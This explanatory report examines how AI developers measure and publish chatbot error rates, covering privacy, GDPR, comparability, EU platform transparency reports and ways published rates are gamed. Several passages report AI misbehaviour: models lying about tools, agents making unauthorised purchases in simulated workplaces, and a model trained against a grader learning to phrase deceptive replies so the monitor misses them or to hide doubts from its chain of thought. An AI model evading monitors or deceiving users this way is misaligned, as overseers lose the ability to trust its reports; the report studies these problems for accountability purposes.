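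Anthropic and the researchers disagree about how realistic the attack is. Anthropic considers planted conversations impractical because an attacker would not know a study's question or sampling dates, and most planted conversations would never be drawn. Annamalai and colleagues respond that outside researchers, or people they know, could have this information. In 2026, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from group descriptions that it planned to publish, and they identified nobody. That test doesn't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic, in describing the threat, assumed an attacker who used only published results.

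For error rates, the attack is mainly a reason to publish counts rather than free-text descriptions, because a count of failures cannot contain details such as the name of a disease. Annamalai and colleagues similarly think this kind of open-ended extraction would be unlikely with an OpenAI system that sorts conversations into fixed categories. They still see some risk for rare conversations if there are hundreds of categories.

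### What privacy costs in accuracy

Protecting users' privacy can make an error rate less accurate, because the developer can't examine all the traffic. OpenAI's study, for example, left out Temporary Chats, business customers and everyone who had opted out of model improvement.

Suppose the eligible conversations make up 60% of traffic and have 20 failures per 100,000 turns, while the rest have 60. The developer would publish a rate of 20, but the true rate would be

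(60% × 20) + (40% × 60) = 36 per 100,000.

People may be more likely to choose a Temporary Chat when they ask about a sexually transmitted infection or a debt they have hidden from a spouse. If so, the published rate would miss many of the conversations in which a wrong answer does the most harm. The rate could also change even if the model stayed the same, for example if a new default setting led more people to share their data.

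Developers could reduce this problem by asking users for separate permission to measure errors and to train models. Someone who doesn't want their messages used to train a model might not mind a program checking whether the answers were right. Developers could also publish the share of traffic they excluded from the error rate.

Using only conversations that people have agreed to make public would avoid most of the privacy problem, but it would make forecasts less accurate. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection of such conversations, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's private data.

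De-identification can itself produce apparent errors. OpenAI suspected this had happened with GPT-5.5's fabricated facts but didn't explain how. The software might delete a landlord's name from a user's message, for example, after which the model makes one up to complete a letter and the grader counts it as a fabrication. OpenAI could test this by having a program grade a small sample before and after removing personal details, though the program would then have to process identifiable conversations.

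Mistakes in grading are also harder to notice when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic had this problem when it let three outside research groups study Claude conversations through Clio. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the text, but some of the questions gave misleading results on Claude traffic. Anthropic removed all the results for one of the University of Oxford group's questions because it suspected that the wording had caused the model to answer incorrectly.

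Anthropic warns against asking a model to name a problem in every conversation without letting it answer "nothing notable". The model will find some fault even in a good reply, so the measured error rate will be too high. Someone who read 50 of the conversations would probably notice this mistake within an hour.

Privacy also limits what developers can count. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they could not track false beliefs that grew over several weeks.

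### Data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous statistics, so a company may publish a broad total without breaching it. But the GDPR does apply to producing that total, because the company starts with conversations it can link to people.

Under the GDPR's rule of purpose limitation, a company may collect personal data only for stated purposes and may not later use them in incompatible ways. The regulation treats statistical work as compatible if the company applies suitable safeguards, such as using no more data than it needs. This makes measuring an error rate easier to justify than targeting advertising based on the same conversations. The company still needs a legal basis and must tell users what it is doing.

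Sensitive data are a bigger obstacle. The GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and several other subjects unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers statistics, but it requires a basis in EU or national law, so a company can't rely on its own view that the work is useful. Chatbot conversations contain a lot of sensitive data, and checking them for bad mental-health advice involves deliberately searching for some of it. A user's consent also doesn't cover other people she mentions. For example, a user who describes her sister's miscarriage can't consent on her sister's behalf.

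A law requiring developers to publish error rates could also provide the legal basis for reading users' conversations. It would have to address sensitive data explicitly. Otherwise, it could require developers to search conversations about illness when another law forbids them to do so.

Anthropic decides whether results are anonymous using three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The results should not single out one person, let anyone match them with other data about that person, or support a specific conclusion about an individual. A total of 105 failures in 300,000 replies easily meets all three criteria, but the three cases in Faroese might not.

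### Contracts and court orders

Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps none of their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues excluded these "Zero Retention" customers from Clio. If the contract allowed it, a developer could grade each reply immediately and keep only a running count. But nobody could later check the grades for mistakes, and the developer could not run the same conversations through a new model. A hospital or bank with such a contract may be better placed than the developer to measure the error rate, since it can keep its own records.

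Courts can also override a company's plans to delete conversations. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That continuing duty ended in September 2025. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations in the case 20 million de-identified conversations, more than 60 times the sample of 300,000 in the example above. A second judge upheld that order in January 2026.

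The news organisations have since asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also accuse it of concealing tools that could search ChatGPT's output for their content. As of early November 2026, the publishers were waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which would decide issues without a trial, according to Rijo's (2026) *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

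The case shows why a developer can't promise that its graded conversations will stay private. If it keeps them so that others can check the error rate, a court may order it to hand them over. Deleting them protects users better but makes the rate harder to verify and may be illegal if the conversations are evidence in a lawsuit.

### Whether existing monitoring answers the objection

People tell chatbots about affairs, debts and suicidal thoughts partly because they believe no one else will know. A law requiring every developer to measure error rates on real traffic would make them all search such conversations, including companies that now delete them immediately. To count bad replies to suicidal users, a grader must first find those users. Unless the developer discards the grader's labels, it creates a list of suicidal users that a hacker could steal or a court could demand. Some users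 might stop asking for help if they knew their conversations were being searched, and the error rates would not include them.

Some users already object to what they believe is human review of their conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent.

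Supporters of disclosure can reply that developers already analyse these conversations. OpenAI had measured GPT-5.4's failure rates on consumer traffic before it published them, so publication did not require reading any more conversations. This reply is convincing for broad totals that a developer already has, and adding a little noise to those totals would deal with the small remaining privacy risk.

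The reply is much weaker for products whose conversations nobody analyses now, because a duty to publish would create new surveillance. Even when a company already reads conversations, its users may not have agreed to it. If the allegation in the class action is true, publishing an error rate would not make the reading acceptable.

A published rate may also require people to read more conversations than an internal one would. A rough figure is often enough for engineers checking whether a new model is worse than the last. A figure that hospitals and regulators will rely on needs a better check, such as having people read 500 flagged replies and 2,000 unflagged ones. The developer could ask the users for permission first, but those who refused might have had different conversations from those who agreed, which could skew the rate.

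A duty limited to totals that developers already calculate would avoid most of these problems. It could exempt traffic from customers with no-retention contracts and require developers to state how much they left out. However, a developer could escape the duty by no longer calculating the totals.

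## Comparing rates between companies and over time

Published figures exist for how often ChatGPT and Claude may feed a user's delusions. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mirrored, reinforced or escalated delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 turns. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations, or 77 in 100,000. ChatGPT looks about 15 times safer on these figures, but its rate is per turn and Claude's is per conversation.

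OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI counted turns, while Anthropic counted conversations. OpenAI's grader flagged one kind of bad reply, while Anthropic's flagged possible effects on the user, including false beliefs unrelated to mental illness. The companies also have different users and took their samples in different months. Together, these differences could account for the whole gap between the two rates, or the true gap could be larger.

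### What the rate is a share of

To convert Anthropic's figure into a rate per turn, a reader would need to know how long the conversations were and how many bad replies each affected one contained. Suppose conversations averaged five turns. If each affected conversation had one bad reply, the rate would be about 15 per 100,000 turns. If each had three, because a chatbot that goes along with a delusion once tends to do so again, the rate would be 46.

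Rates per user depend on how much people use the product. If 20 in 100,000 turns fail, someone who sends 10 messages a week has a 0.2% chance of seeing a failure that week, and someone who sends 200 has about a 4% chance. A company whose users send more messages would report a higher failure rate per user for the same model. Companies also struggle to count users. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) notes that YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people.

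Factual error rates are usually measured per claim or per reply. In conversations that users had flagged, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims. Read literally, "23% more likely to be correct" means that the share of correct claims rose by 23%, for example from 70% to 86%. It could also mean that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%, for example from 30% to 23%.

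The two readings imply very different models. If GPT-5.4 made five claims per reply and errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in a reply was

1 − 0.70⁵ = about 83%.

For that to fall by only 3%, to about 81%, GPT-5.5 would have to make about 11 claims per reply under the literal reading, or about six under the other. The second reading seems more likely, but readers shouldn't have to guess which one is meant.

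Different readers need different error rates. An editor who checks every statement needs to know the share of claims that are wrong, while a tenant who acts on the whole answer needs to know how often a reply contains any error. A more thorough model also tends to have a higher error rate per reply, because each additional claim could be wrong. A developer could publish both rates and the average number of claims per reply, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

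Answer length can change which model scores higher. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, longer answers have more chances to earn points. GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 with answers averaging 4,222 characters, and GPT-5 scored 63.1 with answers averaging 2,904. After OpenAI adjusted for length, GPT-5 scored higher, 57.7 to 50.9.

### Whose rules, and whose grader

When a company measures failures against its own policy, a stricter policy produces a higher rate. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18, so it is a failure if the model does. A rival with no such rule could give teenagers the same replies every day and record no failures. OpenAI's rate would also rise if more teenagers signed up, even if the model behaved as before. Both effects occur even when no one chooses a definition to look good.

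Two companies with identical rules could still get different rates if they use different graders. OpenAI tested how much its monitor for coding agents depended on descriptions of each kind of misbehaviour. It took cases the monitor had rated at severity 3 or above, removed the relevant description from the monitor's instructions and ran the monitor again. The monitor still rated 95% of the cases at severity 2 or above, but it rated fewer than half at severity 3. So a company whose instructions leave out a type of misbehaviour could report fewer than half as many serious cases of that type as a company whose instructions describe it.

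Borderline cases have a similar effect. People at OpenAI labelled 63 real transcripts as on the edge of level 3, and the monitor put 69% of them at level 3 or above and 98% at level 2 or above. A company that published only its count of transcripts at level 3 or above would leave out almost a third of these cases, and a company with a slightly more lenient monitor might leave out most of them.

### Different users

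Even when two companies use the same unit, rules and grader, one can have a worse overall error rate because its users ask harder questions. For example, a larger share of its users might ask medical questions rather than chat casually.

| | Casual use | Error rate, casual | Medical use | Error rate, medical | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90% | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1.9% |
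| Company B | 50% | 0.8% | 50% | 8% | 4.4% |

Company B has a lower error rate in both kinds of conversation, but its overall rate is more than twice as high. This is because half its users ask medical questions, which both companies get wrong about ten times as often as casual ones. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

To remove the effect, a reader can apply one mix of users to both companies. With 70% casual and 30% medical use, the rates are

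A: (70% × 1%) + (30% × 10%) = 3.7%

B: (70% × 0.8%) + (30% × 8%) = about 3.0%.

Now B looks better, as it should. Demographers do the same thing when they compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations.

This seriously weakens the argument that buyers would act on published rates. A hospital that saw only the overall rates of 1.9% and 4.4% would choose Company A and get more wrong answers to medical questions. Choosing at random would have given it an even chance of picking the better company. An overall rate alone can therefore be worse for a buyer than no rate, so any duty to publish should include separate rates for the main kinds of use.

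The same effect can distort one company's figures over time. If Company B's casual users left for a cheaper rival and its medical share rose from 50% to 70%, its overall rate would rise from 4.4% to 5.8% with no change in the model.

### With and without safeguards

An error rate can describe the model alone or the product with its filters and instructions. OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT leave out the filters. Suppose a company reports that its model gives 50 disallowed replies per 100,000, and a filter blocks four-fifths of them, so users see 10. A rival that reported a rate of 20 after filtering would look better, although its users would see twice as many.

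The Astra card describes a test in which OpenAI put models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted how often they did something harmful, such as making an unauthorised purchase. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction that tells the model when to ask the user for approval.

| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | Harmful outcomes with the policy |
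|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Sol caused harm more than five times as often as Astra without the policy, but less than three times as often with it. Sol was slightly better than Luna without the policy and slightly worse with it, though chance could explain such small differences. These tests are deliberately difficult, but comparisons of observed rates could change in the same way.

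The first column applies to companies that write their own instructions for the model, and the second to users of OpenAI's products, who get the policy by default.

### Variation within one model's deployment

A company's rate can also change from week to week while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues looked at weekly figures for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and found that the median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change between models.

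For a typical category, a change in the rate from one quarter to the next is poor evidence that a new model is better or worse. If harassment varied between 40 and 80 cases per 100,000 under the old model, a reader could conclude almost nothing from a rate of 50 in the new model's first two weeks.

Large changes between models, those above the 75th percentile, were bigger than the variation within a deployment. The threefold rise in lying about tools between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, for instance, probably reflects the new model.

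Changes in users' requests or in ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation, and chance probably played a part. In a weekly sample of 15,000 replies, a failure with a true rate of 32 per 100,000 would appear about five times on average, and between one and nine times in most weeks. Larger samples would reduce the variation due to chance but not variation from other causes.

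A developer could publish the weekly rates, or at least their range, next to each average. It could also run the old and new models at the same time, assigning users to each at random. Both models would receive the same mix of questions, so any difference too large to be chance would come from the models. OpenAI already tries out models on some users before release, so it has most of what it needs to run such a comparison.

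### What social media companies reported under EU law

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, including social media companies, to publish the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated content moderation. Under Article 42, platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must break these figures down by official EU language. Removing a harmless post or missing one that breaks the rules is a different kind of error from a chatbot's wrong answer, but EU lawmakers faced the same problem of getting rival companies to publish comparable rates.

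At first, each platform chose its own definition of its error rate. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is the Digital Services Act Truly a Transparency Machine*, TikTok used the share of removed videos and ads that it reinstated after an appeal. X reported how often it overturned suspensions of all kinds, which made the accuracy of automated suspensions hard to judge. Microsoft reported almost no numbers for its search engine Bing. Tech Policy Press' *First Transparency Reports Under Digital Services Act Are Difficult to Compare* describes a six-page report in which Microsoft said it had received no appeals of the relevant kinds.

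Successful appeals are a poor measure of errors. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal one in ten of the wrongful removals and the platform reinstates 4,000 posts, its error rate on TikTok's definition is 0.4%, even though 5% of its removals were wrong. Appeals also don't measure how many harmful posts the platform failed to remove.

Max Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who used to work on trust and safety data at the design company Canva, makes this criticism in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, using figures from Meta. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Davy explains that this suggests Meta was removing more posts that broke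 no rules, but that nobody outside the company can calculate how many, because some people are much more likely to appeal than others. Davy calls the accuracy figures that platforms had published under the Act essentially meaningless.

Davy blames the way the law was written. Before drafting it, the European Commission asked companies which figures they already published voluntarily, and the final list closely resembled their answers, which were mostly counts of removals, appeals and the like. Measuring accuracy requires someone to judge whether each decision in a sample of posts was right. Companies do this internally, and in 2019 a group of experts that Facebook commissioned urged the company to publish the results.

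### The standard template

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a standard reporting template. The largest platforms first used it in reports covering the second half of 2025, due by the end of February 2026. They now must report three figures for each automated system: accuracy (the share of all decisions that are right), precision (here, the share of removals that were justified) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts removed).

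The template also made the reports easier to use. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) points out that readers can now compare how many moderation decisions different platforms made about topics such as scams or the protection of minors. The reports cover the same months, use the same categories and come in a format that software can read. If a platform corrects a report, it must explain the change and keep the old version public for five years. AI developers would do well to copy that rule, because they often recalculate old models' scores with new graders.

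But the template gives no formula for accuracy, precision or recall, and each platform describes and justifies its own method. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures that eight platforms reported. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of posts that break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under about 1% |
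| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under about 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145%, which is impossible |

If all three figures describe the same set of posts, they determine what share of those posts broke the rules:

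share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision].

The part in square brackets is the number of mistakes for each rule-breaking post. The first term counts the posts the system missed, and the second counts the harmless posts it removed.

YouTube's figures fit a sample of ordinary videos, about 1% of which break the rules, while TikTok's fit a sample in which almost everything breaks them. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same posts, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 88%, which is higher than the accuracy it reported. Platforms may have averaged several systems or measured each figure on different content. Either way, no column of this table is a sound basis for ranking them.

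YouTube's accuracy of 98.9% means very little, because a system that never removed anything would have had the same accuracy. YouTube's figures imply that about 10,800 of every million videos broke the rules and that the automated system caught 16 of them. In practice, YouTube probably catches more than that. Its recall, the share of rule-breaking videos caught, may count only those that software removed without human help, for instance. For its ads, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96%.

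TikTok also seems to define recall unusually. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports TikTok's statement that automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, the same figure as its recall. If TikTok calculated recall this way, the figure measures software's share of the moderation work. It would leave out violating posts that both software and moderators missed, which recall is supposed to account for.

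The template also made TikTok's new figures hard to compare with its earlier ones. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, up from 99.12% in the previous half-year. For the second half of 2025 the figure was 91.8%, so the share of wrong decisions appears to have risen tenfold, from 0.8% to 8.2%. A new way of calculating accuracy is a much more likely explanation than a collapse in quality. TikTok also began counting comments in its report for the second half.

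Some platforms didn't follow the instructions. Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their accuracy figures down by country instead of language, and that Pinterest provided no breakdown. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of posts. A chatbot developer would find it easier to report accuracy by language, since nearly every conversation contains text.

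The researchers also compared the reports with a public database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. For the same six months, YouTube reported about 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but the database contained only 170,000. X reported 21 million such actions, and the database had none. Trujillo and colleagues conclude that the template standardised the form of the reports much more than their meaning, and they advise caution in comparing platforms. Outsiders could find these discrepancies only because the law requires two separate records. They would have no similar record to check an AI developer's published error rate against.

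Even so, the law has made public that Facebook puts its systems' recall at 52%, which nobody outside the company could have known before the template. Journalists and regulators can now ask Facebook about this figure, even if it isn't comparable with Instagram's 73% or LinkedIn's 87%.

### What the Act would measure in a chatbot

ChatGPT is not among the eight platforms in that study. Even if the Act's reporting duties apply to it, they would not produce the rates that supporters of disclosure want, because the required figures concern automated moderation. In a chatbot, that would mean systems such as the filters that block replies and the software that suspends accounts. If ChatGPT gave a tenant the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction, the error would not count because no moderation system made it.

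A less prominent part of the template comes closer. It asks platforms how often people are exposed to content that is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, for example as a percentage of all views. If a regulator treated a chatbot's own replies as content on the service, this measure would be similar to OpenAI's rates of disallowed content, measured after filtering. It would cover harassment and instructions for violence, but not most false claims or false reports of finished work. Platforms answer in a text field of at most 5,000 characters, so even full answers may be hard to compare.

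### Making the rates comparable

Platforms in the EU appear to have measured different things under the name "recall", even though the term has a standard meaning in statistics. A common definition therefore has to include more than a name. For a chatbot, it would have to specify at least the unit, the traffic to sample, the test for failure and whether to count failures before or after filtering. One example would be the share of replies with at least one major factual error, in a random sample of all consumer conversations, after filtering, with criteria for what makes an error major.

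Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer guidance on meaning and automatic checks before publication. A simple program could have rejected Snapchat's figures as arithmetically impossible. They also suggest letting companies depart from the template under stated conditions, since some can't provide what it requires.

Fixed definitions are a problem when unexpected cases appear. Davy argues that the people who design such measures need to revise them quickly in response, and that the EU made this difficult by writing its list into the legislation. A law on AI error rates could instead require companies to publish the rates and leave the definitions to a technical body. Whenever that body changed a definition, companies could report the rate under both the old and new definitions for one period.

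Companies could probably agree on a common definition of a false report of finished work, but they are less likely to agree on one for sexual content, where they have deliberately chosen different policies. For sexual content, each company could publish one rate under its own policy and another under a shorter list of things that all of them forbid.

A shared grader would remove one source of difference, but only if it worked equally well on every company's replies. A grader built by one developer might be more lenient towards replies that resemble those of the developer's own model. Some graders also read the model's chain of thought, which companies may not want to run through a rival's software or give to an outside body.

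Companies could keep their own graders and test them all on the same labelled conversations. This would work for common failures but not for rare ones. If a grader wrongly flags 10 in 100,000 good replies, a test set of 1,000 good replies will probably contain none of its false alarms. But if the true failure rate is 20 per 100,000, those false alarms would raise the published rate by half. For rare failures, it would be better for outside reviewers to check a sample of the replies each grader flagged, provided the company can protect users' privacy.

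Reweighting is easy once companies publish separate rates for each kind of use, but someone has to choose the mix of uses. If one company has a lower error rate for every use, as Company B did, the mix affects only the size of its lead. Otherwise, the mix can change which company has the lower overall rate. Suppose Company C makes errors in 0.5% of casual conversations and 12% of medical ones. Its overall rate is lower than Company B's if less than about 7% of use is medical, and higher if more is. No mix is correct for everyone, because a hospital could weight the medical rate heavily and a games company could ignore it. The separate rates are therefore more useful than any official ranking.

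Reweighting also can't correct for differences within a category. Company B's medical questions might come from nurses asking about drug interactions, while Company A's might come from people asking how long a cold lasts. Dividing medical questions into narrower groups would help, but each group would contain fewer conversations, so its error rate would be less certain. Testing every company's model on the same public conversations would avoid the problem, but it wouldn't measure what each company's own users encounter.

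The most cautious remedy is to compare each company only with itself. This removes many differences in policy and product, but the Astra card says that even OpenAI's scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones, because its policies, graders and test data keep changing. OpenAI also changed its simulation method between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The solution is to measure the old model again with the new tools. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5's results on challenging prompts because OpenAI had changed its graders since the original card.

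A developer that did this for every release would give its existing customers a fair idea of whether the product was improving, but it wouldn't help someone choosing between ChatGPT and Claude. For now, a buyer with enough work to justify the effort would do better to give both products a few hundred of its own past tasks and have the same people check the answers.

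## How companies could game a published rate, or stop measuring it

Two honest companies can publish different error rates for equally good products. Once buyers or regulators act on those rates, each company has a reason to prefer the method that gives the lowest rate.

### A lower number from the same model

Suppose a developer grades 100,000 replies over three months and finds errors in 2,000 of them, or 2%. The table shows how it could publish a rate of 0.6% without changing the model. The values are invented, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

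| Change | Errors counted | Replies counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 100,000 | 2.0% |
| Count only "major" errors | 1,400 | 100,000 | 1.4% |
| Tell the grader to flag an error only when it is certain | 1,050 | 100,000 | about 1.1% |
| Leave out the company's medical assistant | 630 | 90,000 | 0.7% |
| Report only the best month | 180 | 30,000 | 0.6% |

The company could defend most of these changes. For example, users may not care about minor errors, and a cautious grader raises fewer false alarms. This makes gaming hard to prove, and the people who do it may not think of it as gaming.

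One remedy is to set the method before anyone sees the results, as Williams and colleagues did when they committed to the days they would count for GPT-5.4. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, propose a broader version called an evaluation contract. Before using data from a deployed AI system to compare it with others, an evaluator would state which ability the claim concerns, which outcomes count, how much use the data cover and under what conditions, how the company collected the data, and what the comparison is.

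Fixing the method in advance would stop the company from picking the best month afterwards, but not from choosing a lenient grader at the start or leaving out the medical assistant every year. If the company also had to state what share of its traffic the rate covers, readers would see that 10% was missing. They still wouldn't know that the error rate in that 10% was 4.2%, six times the published 0.7%.

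A developer can also use the grader in training and penalise every reply it flags. Suppose 2% of replies are deceptive and the grader catches 84% of them, so the published rate is about 1.7%. If training stops the model from producing half of the deceptive replies the grader used to catch, the published rate halves and users are better off. But the model may instead learn to word those replies so that the grader misses them, or to leave its doubts out of its chain of thought. The published rate still halves, but users get as many deceptive replies as before.

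The developer can't tell from the rate which of these has happened. To find out, it could keep a second grader out of training and have people check a sample of the replies that neither grader flagged. But two graders built on similar models may miss the same errors. And if the developer uses the second grader's scores to choose which version of a model to release, it will gradually start to train against that grader too.

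### Declining to answer

A model can also lower its error rate by abstaining, or declining to answer when it might be wrong. Setting the definitions in advance doesn't prevent this, because abstaining changes the model's behaviour without changing how errors are measured.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Its developer then makes it more cautious, and it declines the 200 hardest questions. It would have got 60 of those wrong and 140 right.

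| | Answers everything | Declines the 200 hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 760 |
| Wrong | 100 | 40 |
| Declined | 0 | 200 |
| Error rate among answers | 10% | 5% |

The error rate halves, but users lose 140 correct answers to avoid 60 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if one wrong answer does more harm than about 2.3 right answers do good (140 ÷ 60). This is probably true when someone asks about the dose of a heart drug, but probably not when they are trying to remember the name of a film.

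Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, measures how often models abstain. Its benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, according to *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + declined questions),

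or how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

Leading models differed widely on this measure in autumn 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 guessed 50% of the time at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guessed 11% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 4%. In November, the firm reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time.

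The hallucination rate doesn't measure how many questions a model can answer correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. A model that small can't hold much information about law or medicine, so it probably declined to answer nearly every question.

The firm therefore also publishes accuracy and a combined index. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience Index* explains that the index rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise declining. It runs from -100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that out of 100 questions Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong, Opus got about 65 right and 17 wrong, and each declined the rest. A lawyer who checks every citation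 might prefer Opus, but someone who can't check the answers would be safer with Carbon.

For the model in the table above, the hallucination rate would fall from 100% to 17%, which looks like a large improvement. But the index would drop from 80 to 72. A developer that published only one of these numbers could choose the one that suited it.

The remedy is for companies to publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers together. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-5 when it reported the number of correct claims per reply alongside the error rates.

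Paired figures are harder to produce for real conversations than for a benchmark. Users' questions don't come with an answer key, so the developer would need people or another model to work out what users lost when the model declined. A chatbot can also avoid a question without refusing it. If a tenant asks how long she has to contest an eviction and the chatbot replies that deadlines vary and a lawyer could help, the reply is accurate but nearly useless. The grader needs a rule for such replies, and a lenient rule would count them as adequate answers.

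### Surgeons who turned patients away

Surgeons could improve their figures in a similar way after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery. New York released hospitals' rates from December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates from 1992, and Pennsylvania released both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who has examined a patient knows things that no database records. Surgeons could therefore improve their rates by turning away the riskiest patients. In a 1996 survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said these report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

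Early studies found that death rates among bypass patients had fallen, and concluded that the report cards had greatly improved care. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) objected in *Is More Information Better?* that if surgeons were operating on healthier people, deaths after surgery would fall even if surgery was no better, and the studies would miss what happened to the patients surgeons had turned away.

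They therefore studied elderly Americans who had had heart attacks, whether or not they went on to have surgery. Their data covered 1.77 million such patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, between 1987 and 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little chance to choose these patients. The researchers estimated the effect of the report cards as

(change in New York and Pennsylvania) − (change in other states).

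The researchers measured how ill patients already were by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year. That cost fell by about 4% to 5% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, relative to other states, but did not fall among heart attack patients. Surgeons had apparently shifted towards operating on healthier people.

The report cards also raised the share of heart attack patients who had bypass surgery within a year by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. All of the extra operations went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. These healthier patients benefited slightly. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, another treatment for blocked arteries, and more second heart attacks. The share of sicker patients who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%.

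When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, as the earlier studies had, they found that the share who died within a year had fallen by about one percentage point. The published measure improved even though the sickest patients were getting worse care.

This is strong evidence of selection, though it covers only the first few years. The finding on deaths is weaker than the one on heart failure, because deaths among sicker heart attack patients rose significantly in only one of the two main analyses. Dranove and colleagues say the long-run benefits could be large, because poor surgeons might stop operating and others might improve. The report cards also seem to have helped some patients find better hospitals, since teaching hospitals in the two states began to treat sicker heart attack patients. Chen and Meinecke later also found both patient selection and better quality when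 report cards were public, according to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012).

Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness, not just those who have an operation, which would make it harder to improve the figures by turning people away. California and Wisconsin reported deaths by illness. After they began, heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to states without report cards, and the researchers found no robust evidence that surgeons were selecting patients. This suggests that disclosure can improve outcomes, but the evidence is thin. The two states' report cards used cruder data, so the researchers had expected them to have little effect, and California's took effect only in 1994, the last year of the study.

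For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to count every question users ask, including the ones it declines. In the example of 1,000 questions, the share without a right answer rises from 10% to 24% when the model becomes more cautious. This measure would discourage needless refusals, but it counts "I don't know" as just as bad as a wrong dose, so it would work best alongside the error rate.

### Self-driving test cars in California

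Starting in 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their mileage and "disengagements" every year. A disengagement occurred when the self-driving mode switched off because of a technical failure, or when the test driver had to take over for safety. Companies decided which events fit this definition.

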